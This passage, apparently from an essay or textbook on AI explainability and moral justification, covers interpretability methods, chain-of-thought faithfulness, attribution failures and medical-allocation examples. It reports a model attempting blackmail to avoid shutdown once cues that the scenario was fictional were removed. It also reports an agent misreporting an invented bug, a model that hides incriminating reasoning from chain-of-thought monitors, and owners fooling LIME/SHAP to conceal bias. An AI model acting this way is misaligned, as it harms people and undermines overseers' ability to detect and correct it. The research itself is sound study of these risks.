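Researchers can find such a path by building an attribution graph. They choose a prompt and an output token, and rewrite the model's calculations in terms of sparse features like those above. They then estimate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, much as a gradient method estimates how much each input contributes to an output, and keep the strongest links. The rewritten version only approximates the model, so the graph is a hypothesis that they have to test by intervening on the original model.

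Researchers commonly use three interventions. Ablation removes a feature by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from h. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, so that h becomes h + αdᵢ. Patching replaces an activation, or part of one, with its value from another prompt. In each case, the later layers run as usual on the altered h, and researchers compare the result with the original output.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used ablation to check a probe that distinguishes true from false statements. They told Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, to answer such statements incorrectly, then ranked SAE features by how strongly the probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped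 1%. This preprint is a small study of one model and one probe, but its results fit the older ones.

A larger set of experiments comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation disposes a model to say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they calculate

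J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

over many positions in a thousand texts. J_ℓ records how a small change to each number in h at layer ℓ typically changes each number at the final layer. Multiplying h by J_ℓ, and then applying the model's own procedure for turning final activations into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. For the prompt about webs, "spider" appears in the lists from the middle layers, although it occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer.

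To test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 used this representation, they measured how much of h lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test with 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

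Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, because the direction for "spider" might already contain some "8", in which case swapping it would just insert a new answer. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal before it computed the number.

Another of their experiments distinguishes whether a concept is present in the model's activations from whether the model uses it for a task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each in an obvious but unnamed language, with four kinds of task. For a Spanish passage, the lens listed "Spanish" in all four tasks. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. The model answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous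 author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

The model could hardly have continued in Spanish without information about the language, so it must have used another representation of the language that the swap did not change. When an intervention has no effect, researchers can therefore rule out only the representation they changed. The model may still use the same information in another form.

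The lens also has limits. It can only name concepts that have a single-token name, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. It describes a part of the activations that never accounts for more than 10% of their variance. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless compare this part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) takes no position on that comparison, but shows mathematically that the lens favours certain kinds of features over others. A concept's absence from the lens's lists is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

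### Self-explanation

All of these methods require access to the activations and a specialist to interpret them. Since a language model writes text, a user can also ask it to explain itself. The best-known form of self-explanation is the chain of thought, the text a model writes as its reasoning before it answers. Users can get one by asking the model to reason step by step, and developers train many models to write one without being asked.

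A chain of thought can affect the answer, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A model that has written down an intermediate result no longer has to carry it in its activations. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this. When they removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if the model wrote out its steps than if it answered directly.

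An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have affected that answer. The model generates the explanation like any other text, so it may give reasons that usually accompany such an answer, whether or not they influenced this one. A chain of thought written before the answer can also leave out something that influenced it, so researchers have to test its faithfulness separately.

Self-explanation is attractive for ethical purposes because it takes the same form as the reasons people give. A chain of thought might include the fact that a patient has waited a long time, followed by an argument that waiting should count. A list of features contains no such argument. However, the argument can be good even if something else determined the answer.

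### What such findings could say about a moral decision

Ahsan and Wallace combined several of these methods in a medical application. They ran two versions of Gemma-2 on the discharge notes of patients who had reported their race as Black or white, and trained a probe to predict race from SAE features. In each model, the most predictive feature activated on references to African Americans, and also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

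This showed only that the association was present. Ahsan and Wallace then gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering with the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' stated reasons mentioned race, even though the prompt required each answer to begin with the patient's race. The prompt also required a "yes" or "no" before the reasons, so the reasons were explanations after the fact, although Ahsan and Wallace call them chains of thought.

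Hardly anyone would defend treating a patient as a threat because she is Black, so the result is a serious warning against using these models for this purpose. But the researchers had artificially strengthened the feature, so they showed only that race could change the answer. To test whether it did so for a particular patient, they would have to remove the feature while the model processes her record and see whether the answer changes.

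Ahsan and Wallace tried removing the race features in more realistic tasks, such as deciding whether a patient should get pain medication. The models' preference for "yes" over "no" differed with the stated race in all five comparisons. Removing the race features left the difference unchanged in three comparisons and reduced it only slightly in two, while an instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced it in four. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases, race may be spread over many features and mixed up with medical concepts. A hospital therefore could not show that a model doesn't discriminate by reporting that removing a "race feature" left its output unchanged.

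If removing the feature turned a refusal into an offer, the patient would have strong evidence that something the feature represents had counted against her, but she would still need to find out what. In the smaller model, the feature was also active on gestational hypertension, a condition more common among Black patients, so removing it might remove a prejudice, a relevant medical fact, or both. Ahsan and Wallace do not want to remove all influence of race, because some clinical information associated with it can matter to care. Whether that information should count in a given decision is a medical and moral question that researchers can't answer by examining the activations.

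Interventions can also show that a model made a seemingly right decision for doubtful reasons. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, but its perfect record had depended partly on recognising that the scenario was a fictional test, which is no reason to think blackmail would be wrong in a real situation.

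Gurnee and colleagues also studied representations related to ethics. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted during its work and asked for them. They then tested it, without asking for reflections, on cases where an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Removing the directions that represented 176 words related to ethics and reflection, such as "ethical" and "honestly", raised the score to 0.22 but had no effect on the model without this training. On a second test of deception, the removal undid only part of the improvement.

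These representations evidently helped make the reports more honest. If a hospital ran a similar test on its kidney model and found that a representation of "fairness" had affected the ranking, it would know that the word in the model's explanations referred to something that influenced the result. The patient from the badly served district could still ask what the model counts as fair.

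## Whether an explanation is true of the model and holds for other cases

Suppose the hospital tells the kidney patient that she got no offer because she would benefit too little from a transplant. Most doctors would find that reason sensible, but it is false, because the model gave her a high expected benefit. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it seems right to the people who hear it, but not faithful, meaning that it doesn't state what produced her score. For the 2017 horse classifier, "there was a copyright tag on the picture" is a faithful explanation of the output but an implausible one, because a copyright tag is an absurd reason for calling an animal a horse.

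People tend to accept plausible explanations, so asking them whether an explanation looks right can't show that it is faithful. Researchers have to test the explanation against the model.

### Deleting inputs and randomising weights

The most common test deletes inputs. If an attribution ranks an input first, removing that input should change the output more than removing any other. If a removed input counts as 0, the kidney patient's score changes by 40 points when the long wait is removed, 20 when her district's poor follow-up is removed and 10 when the high benefit is removed. The test therefore ranks follow-up above benefit. The narrow LIME fit agrees, but her Shapley values against the patient (0,0,0) rank benefit above follow-up, with 40 for the wait, 20 for benefit and −10 for follow-up. These values are correct. They differ from the test results because the deletion test measures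 the effect of removing one input from the full case, whereas a Shapley value averages an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. A method can therefore do badly on the test because it measures something else.

Deletion works less well for pictures. A photograph with a grey hole where the dog's ears were resembles nothing in the training data, and the hole itself may change the classifier's output. Remove and Retrain, a test described in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), deals with this by retraining the model with and without the inputs that the explanation ranked highest. But the retrained model is not the one that made the decision. Krishna and colleagues add that people who rely on post hoc explanations often have no access to the underlying model, so they couldn't retrain it.

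A third test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and compares the heat maps from before and after. The random network has learned nothing, so if the two maps look much the same, they can only reflect the picture, for example its edges, and the method is useless for explaining what the trained network learned. A method whose maps do change may still mark the wrong region.

### When methods disagree

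Because there is no agreed measure of faithfulness, many users compare several methods and hope they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanations. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against it. This data scientist would have trusted the model based on the first explanation and distrusted it based on the second.

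The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. For the kidney patient, the top two inputs were W and P by LIME weight and W and B by Shapley value, so the feature agreement for k = 2 is one half. Rank agreement counts a shared input only if it has the same place in both lists. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top eleven words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On data about American criminal defendants, ten of the fifteen pairs sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about patches of pixels, but Integrated Gradients and another gradient method had a rank correlation of 0.001 over single pixels.

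Sarpong and Commey reply that there is no reason to expect methods that compute different quantities to agree. They consider a disagreement informative only if both methods use the same baseline and fill in missing inputs the same way, and they say users should check this before drawing conclusions from it.

That reply shows that the methods aren't wrong, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them, and practitioners don't seem to choose on principle. When Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

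### What an attribution leaves open

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more damaging result about methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Completeness is Shapley's efficiency axiom, which here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

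A simple case shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose a lender's score is such a sum, and h(x) is the part that depends on income x. The two properties leave only one possible attribution for income:

φ = h(x) − E[h(X)]

where X is the income of a random applicant from the baseline. If h(x) is 30 and the average is 10, income gets +20. But the formula contains no information about whether h is rising or falling at x. The lender could bend the curve near the applicant's income in any direction, keep its height at x, and adjust it elsewhere so that the average stayed at 10. She would still see +20. If she concludes that a higher income would raise her score, she is guessing.

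Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. Pick any behaviour of the model near x and any attribution whatever, and some model has both. Now let someone use the attribution alone to decide whether the output rises or falls with an input. Let p be the guaranteed chance of recognising a rising model and q the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling one. Then

p + q ≤ 1,

and tossing a coin already achieves p = q = ½.

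The theorem assumes inputs that vary over a range, a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the case, and a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way, which includes ordinary neural networks. It also describes the worst case, and training might produce models whose attributions are more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and comparing the attributions with how the networks' outputs changed when an input changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether to raise or lower an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

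People draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The kidney patient's district also received a value of zero against the baseline (0,0,1), although good follow-up would have brought her an offer.

There are ways around the result. The theorem doesn't cover linear models, and a gradient correctly describes very small changes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions, but that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed. For the kidney patient, this would mean giving benefit and follow-up 10 points jointly, without dividing the points between them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times to answer the specific question. But a question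 about one person, such as whether her district mattered, may need only a few runs, even for a model with hundreds of inputs.

### Explanations that hide bias

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest model owner could manipulate explanations. LIME and KernelSHAP query a model on altered cases, many of which don't look like real people. An owner can therefore build a system that applies a biased rule to real applicants and a harmless one to the artificial cases, so that the explanation describes the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues hid extremely racist classifiers from both methods this way on several real datasets.

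They showed that a model's owner could fool LIME and SHAP, but they did not catch a company doing it. Still, a regulator shouldn't accept LIME or SHAP output as proof of fairness from an organisation that controls the model and would suffer if the model looked unfair. A comparison of the model's decisions about real applicants would be harder to fool, because the owner would have to make those decisions fair to pass.

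### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Such failures support Cynthia Rudin's case for avoiding black boxes in high-stakes decisions. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) quotes her argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. It follows, on her argument, that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere.

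The argument shows that the explanation is wrong somewhere, but not necessarily about the person asking. The narrow LIME fit gives the correct score for six of the eight kinds of kidney patient, including the one it was meant for. An explanation that states the region it covers, such as Günther and colleagues' cards, can be simpler than the model and entirely correct within that region. With hundreds of inputs, however, no one knows where the errors are without going back to the model. People who use an interpretable model do not have to search for such errors.

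Defenders of black boxes answer that accuracy requires complexity. Peters grants this for the sake of argument, but notes that Rudin denies it is always true. The objection is much stronger for language models, because, as Moshkovitz and colleagues concede, nobody has an interpretable substitute for them. *Proto-lm* (2023) tried to make a language model interpretable by having it classify texts by their similarity to typical examples, or prototypes. People reproduced the model's outputs better when they saw these prototypes than when they saw random examples. But the outputs were labels, such as whether a film review was positive, which are far simpler than written answers to arbitrary questions. A hospital that scores patients on a few dozen recorded facts, by contrast, should try an interpretable model first and measure how much accuracy it loses, if any.

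### Whether a chain of thought admits what mattered

Language models can explain themselves in words. These explanations need no baselines or kernels, but they can still be unfaithful to the model. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a supposed expert's suggestion. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features shifted the models' answers and that the chains of thought never mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that the answers depended on the text more in some tasks than in others. If a model reaches the same answer whatever its chain of thought contains, the chain is unlikely to have produced the answer.

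The standard test is now to ask a model a question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably made the difference, and a faithful chain of thought should cite it as a reason. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried this with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought cited the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and those of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did so 39% of the time.

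Young extended the test to twelve models whose weights are public. He used 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, and another revealed a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The least faithful model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases and the most faithful in 89.9%, with little relation to model size. Models acknowledged the stolen key most often (79.4%) and their own supposed earlier answer least often (35.5%).

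These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. Young's main judge, another language model, classified whether the chain of thought relied on the hint, which gave an overall rate of 69.7%. A second procedure, which first searched for telltale phrases, gave 82.6%. For the professor's hint, the two rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. A model can easily mention the professor and then write out a derivation as if it had reached the answer alone, so mentioning the hint isn't the same as admitting to relying on it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly double its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to his blunter hints, a possible update to the model and looser criteria, so a single figure for the model's faithfulness would not mean much.

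In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A person affected by a decision will usually receive only the final answer, so even a faithful chain of thought may not help her.

Hint tests may become obsolete as models improve, even if the models become no more faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tests need models that are swayed by hints, and newer models increasingly aren't. Newer models may also reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observers were less able to detect misbehaviour from its chain of thought. Astra was better at controlling what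 it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information, though the evidence came largely from tests in which it was instructed to evade monitoring.

### Predicting the next output

Simulatability is how well an explanation lets a person predict the model's outputs on other inputs. Researchers can measure it without knowing what went on inside the model, which is an advantage over the tests above. They show people some of the model's outputs, with or without explanations, and check how well those people predict its outputs in new cases.

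In an early study, *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation on people, using text and tabular data. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with tabular data, and explanations by prototype helped people predict the effect of changing the input. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

Plain-language explanations have not much improved people's ability to predict a model's answers in other cases. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no variations of a question it had already answered. With GPT-4's own explanation, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants first made predictions without the explanation, so some of this small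 gain may come from seeing the questions a second time. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer led a participant to abandon a correct prediction.

Mayne and colleagues got better results with language models as the predictors. They asked 18 models to judge cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had diabetes, and to explain each answer. Five other models then predicted the answer for a real case that differed in at most two respects. If a₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and a₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

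(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. It was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped slightly more than one from another company's model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own criteria. This is real evidence against dismissing self-explanations altogether. It doesn't show that a patient could make the same use of them, and in 5–15% of cases all five predictors went wrong with the explanation in front of them.

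The gain also depends on which new cases the researchers choose. Suppose someone knows that the kidney patient was refused and predicts a refusal for everyone else. Among the three patients who differ from her in one answer, this guess is right for two and the narrow LIME fit is right for all three, so the gain is 100%. If the researchers add the three patients who differ in two answers, the guess and the LIME fit are each right for five of the six, so the gain drops to zero.

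### Like cases

The LIME fit gives the wrong result for a second kidney patient, coded (1,0,0), who has waited a long time, does not have a high expected benefit, and lives in a district with good follow-up care. The fit starts everyone at 40 points, adds 40 for a long wait, and deducts 20 only for poor follow-up care. It therefore predicts a score of 80 for her, which would mean an offer, but the model gives her 60, which means a refusal.

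The fit is easy to defend as a description of the model, because the hospital calculated it for the first patient and her nearest neighbours, and the second patient lies outside that region. It is harder to defend if the hospital offered the weights as its reasons. In ethics, a reason for treating one person in a certain way must hold for everyone whose case is similar in the relevant respects. If good follow-up adds 20 points, the second patient can ask why she didn't get them. The hospital may answer that follow-up matters only when there is a high benefit to protect. That might be a relevant difference, but the three weights don't include it. The hospital gave the first patient a reason without its condition, and the omission became clear only when the second patient's case was considered.

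Explanation methods also define similarity between cases differently from ethics. LIME measures how far apart two files are, so it would treat two patients as dissimilar if their files differed in a dozen details, even if none of those details should affect who gets a kidney. Two other patients may be close by LIME's measure but differ in a single answer that matters a great deal morally. An explanation can therefore be faithful throughout its neighbourhood and still give no guidance about the cases a patient would compare with her own.

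Stated principles can fail in the same way. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The principle favours continuing in both versions, so it can't be the whole reason for both answers. The average gain in predictability was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes.

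People are inconsistent too, and often wrong about why they decided something. Peters describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other picture. Most did not notice, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Some philosophers conclude that human decisions are as opaque as those of AI systems. Peters replies that they overlook how giving a reason affects a person's later decisions. A manager who says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience has an incentive to treat the next applicant accordingly, because others now expect it of her. Her statement may be inaccurate about the first decision and still make later ones more predictable.

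A LIME fit for the first kidney patient has no effect on how the model scores the second. A chain of thought can influence the answer that follows it, but it won't constrain the model's answer for the next patient unless someone carries it over to that case. The hospital's staff would themselves have to commit to applying a reason consistently across patients. Before giving a reason, they would check it against other patients' scores, and when they came to the case (1,0,0), they would either state the missing condition or change the model.

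## The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose the hospital gives the kidney patient the formula, along with the scores of all eight kinds of patient. She can now work out her own score of 70 and everyone else's. She may still think that the hospital had no right to deduct 20 points because of the clinics near her home. More detail about the model won't resolve her objection, because she already knows how it reached the score and is asking whether the hospital should have acted on it.

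### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers of action distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. Maria Alvarez's *Reasons for Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines normative reasons, roughly, as those that a well-informed, impartial observer would judge to favour or justify an action. Motivating reasons are those that the person acting takes to favour her action and that guide her in it. T. M. Scanlon describes a normative reason as "a consideration that counts in favour of" an action. Babic and colleagues quote this phrase and also cite Jonathan Dancy's remark that "motivating" and "normative" only indicate which question we are asking about a reason. The same consideration can be both a motivating reason and a good normative one, as when a surgeon gives a kidney to a man because he will soon die without it.

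A reason can explain a decision without justifying it. Babic and colleagues give the example of John, who suspects that he has caught a disease carried in the blood. A donation van is visiting his university, and he knows that the transfusion service will test his blood and tell him if he is infected. His doctor could do the same test, but he can't be bothered to go, so he gives blood. His wish for a test explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he puts other people at risk when he could find out just as well from his doctor. Sometimes a person has no normative reasons at all. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man, Galahad, whose false beliefs and crazy desires fully explain what he is doing but do nothing to justify it.

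A kidney model doesn't regard any consideration as favouring an offer, so by Alvarez's definition it has no motivating reasons. We can still ask whether the factors that produced the patient's score were a good basis for refusing her, without supposing that the model believes or wants anything.

"Justified" is ambiguous too, since a doctor may be justified in believing a model's output or in acting on it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, calls these epistemic and normative justification, and notes that a doctor may need the first to have the second. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, whom he discusses, argue that people are justified in believing an AI system's results, such as a recommended chemotherapy dose, if a reliable process produces them. On their view, a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces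 might do well on a test and still not count as reliable, because expert knowledge doesn't support judging criminality by facial structure.

Even a perfectly reliable output leaves the moral question open. Babic and colleagues describe a model, loosely based on one from Stanford University, that predicts when patients will die. A doctor might have excellent reasons to believe its prediction and still wonder whether to tell the patient, since the news could disrupt the rest of his life. The hospital might also have years of records proving that transplanted kidneys fail more often in the patient's district. Those records would justify a belief about kidneys, but they wouldn't settle whether the hospital may hold that fact against her.

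### Why an explanation alone does not justify

With these distinctions, we can set out the central argument:

1. A faithful explanation states what produced the output.
2. A justification states what favours the decision.
3. The fact that something produced an output does not entail that it favours the decision.

Therefore, a faithful explanation does not by itself justify the decision.

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) illustrates the difference with chess. If a player moves a piece because he thinks the board will look more balanced, that reason explains the move but doesn't justify it. The move may still be the best one available, in which case reasons he never considered justify it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs that weighs all the accepted factors properly, except that it reduces a patient's chance of a fair allocation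 by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone can understand this algorithm, and people who do will trust it less.

The reasons in both examples are silly, so someone might accept them and still expect a sensible-looking explanation to justify a decision. The kidney patient's case suggests otherwise. Her explanation is the arithmetic behind her 70 points, including the loss of 20 for poor follow-up care. Keep that fixed and vary the facts around the model:

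- The doctors judge expected benefit only from her medical tests, and kidneys really do fail more often without follow-up. The deduction is then a fair sign that she would benefit less than her tests suggest.
- The doctors already allow for her district when they judge expected benefit, so the model penalises her twice, which is unjust.
- The deduction is medically accurate, but the hospital closed the clinic in her district and could cheaply arrange follow-up by other means. People who agree on all of this may still disagree about whether she should lose the kidney over it.

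The explanation is the same in each case and is true whether the deduction is fair or unjust, so it can't entail that the refusal was right. To justify the refusal, the hospital would have to add the missing facts and a moral claim, for instance that scarce organs should go where they will last longest. It would also have to defend that claim against people who would give more weight to treating districts equally. The result might be a good justification, but its decisive parts would come from outside the model.

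One objection is that "explanation" often means more than it does in this argument. When Robbins's daughter hits her brother, Robbins wants an answer like "he took my favorite stuffed animal", which he can accept or reject as a reason, rather than a report that she raised her right arm and moved it forward at high velocity. If an explanation must offer reasons of this sort, then some explanations do attempt to justify. But LIME weights and Shapley values are not explanations in that sense, because they give only the share or effect of each input. Some researchers want systems to give people reasons they can assess, and the argument does not settle whether such systems would succeed.

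### When the way a decision came about is part of what makes it right

A more serious objection to the claim that a justification states what favours the decision is that some decisions are right only if people reached them in the right way. The justification for such a decision must include how people reached it.

Babic and colleagues give an extreme example in which a hundred patients are waiting for an organ. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. An algorithm puts all the white patients in the first fifty places. A Black patient called Tom is 57th and wants to know why. This order seems hard to justify by its results. But if the hospital had assigned the places by a fair lottery, one could argue that the order was acceptable despite how it looks. Babic and colleagues think a lottery might be a defensible way to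 distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency, though normally not organs. Even if they are right about organs, the example shows that "a fair lottery produced this order" can both explain Tom's place and form part of its justification.

It also shows how much then depends on the explanation being true. A fair lottery would put all fifty white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws, so Tom has good reason to doubt that one was held.

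The same idea is familiar from criminal trials. Buijsman describes John Rawls's view that a procedure such as a trial is just if it leads to the right result often enough, and that a verdict is then justified if the court followed the procedure. He also cites Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who add that a defendant must have the opportunity to speak and present evidence even if the court could reach the right verdict without hearing her. On either view, nobody can tell whether a verdict was justified without knowing something about how the court reached it. Babic and colleagues generally think that an appeal court should examine a judge's stated reasons and ignore her motives, but they make an exception for a judge who took a bribe.

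The objection shows that explanations can be relevant to justification, but not that an explanation is enough. Tom could still reply that a lottery is the wrong way to distribute organs, and the hospital would need a moral argument to answer him.

The usual explanation methods also leave out the facts about procedure that matter most. In another of Babic and colleagues' examples, a health service treats the sickest patients during a flu outbreak, notices that most of those treated are white, and switches to treating the poorest. The overall result may be racially balanced, but the patients can fairly object to the change of rule halfway through, or at least demand a reason. If the kidney hospital had adopted its formula a week before it scored the patient, her Shapley values would be the same as if it had used that formula for ten years, and they wouldn't show whether anyone had listened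 to her.

### When an explanation defeats a justification

An explanation may reveal that a decision is unjustified even if it can't establish that the decision is justified. Robbins (2019) imagines a police officer who tells a judge that an offender is "high-risk". If the officer explains that she threatened to do more harm once she was free, the judge may accept the label. If he explains that she is dark-skinned and looks menacing, the judge should reject it, even if she really is dangerous. Robbins wants judges to be able to assess an algorithm's label in the same way, which requires knowing the considerations behind it.

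A real case of this kind comes from American health care, where health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm, typical of an approach that affects millions of patients. Among patients to whom the algorithm gave the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, as signs of uncontrolled illness showed. The researchers estimated that this bias reduced the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half, and that correcting it would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

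As Obermeyer and colleagues explain, the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and health systems treated that as a measure of need. Cost is a natural proxy because sick people usually need more treatment. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them. In a hypothetical case, an illness might lead to $10,000 of treatment for a white patient and $7,000 for a Black patient. A perfect forecast of costs would rank the white patient higher even though the two are equally ill. Making the algorithm better at predicting cost would therefore not have removed the bias.

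The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they replaced the target with one that combined predicted costs with predicted health, measured by the number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports a reduction of 84%. The new target is still a proxy for need, since two patients with three chronic conditions each may need very different amounts of help. Someone had to decide that a count of conditions was a close enough measure.

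The obvious defence of such a programme is that it gives extra help to the patients who need it most, which would be a good normative reason if it were true. Once people knew that the scores tracked spending, and that spending tracked access to care, this defence failed for the patients the algorithm had passed over.

A feature attribution would probably not have revealed this. It would have divided a patient's predicted cost among the inputs, perhaps with complete accuracy, but the fault lay in choosing to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing scores with patients' actual health. This supports Maya Krishnan's argument, which Buijsman reports, that people can detect discrimination from the distribution of outcomes without being able to explain the model. But the comparison showed only that something was wrong. To know what to change, the researchers and the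 manufacturer also needed to know why it happened, which required an explanation of the whole system, including what its designers had built it to predict.

The kidney hospital should therefore also check how the three inputs on its index card are estimated. If its doctors estimate expected benefit (B) from how much treatment similar patients received in the past, B may have the same fault as the risk score, and no analysis of the formula would reveal it.

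### Outputs that nobody can check

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that explanations from current post hoc methods have no ethical value, even for exposing discrimination. He first asks whether anyone can check an output. If a classifier labels a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right. If a program suggests a chess move, the rest of the game gives some indication of whether the move was good. But if a hiring system selects the "best candidate", nothing that happens later can confirm that choice. The person may do well despite having been a poor choice, and a rejected applicant might have done better. Robbins calls outputs of this kind "ideals". He also considers generative AI output impossible to verify, although people can check individual factual claims in it.

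The kidney model's ranking is an ideal in this sense. A transplant that lasts twenty years doesn't prove that the kidney went to the right patient. The hospital can check one part of the ranking, the doctors' forecast of benefit, but only for patients who receive a kidney.

Robbins argues that an explanation is ethically superfluous when people can check the output. A doctor who can order a biopsy already has the control she needs over the diagnosis, and learning that the classifier responded to the edge of the mole doesn't give her any more. This is convincing when the classifier calls a mole cancerous. But if it calls the mole harmless, the doctor may not order a biopsy even though she could, and a mistake could go unnoticed until the cancer has spread. A heat map showing that the classifier had responded to a ruler beside the mole would give her a good reason to order one.

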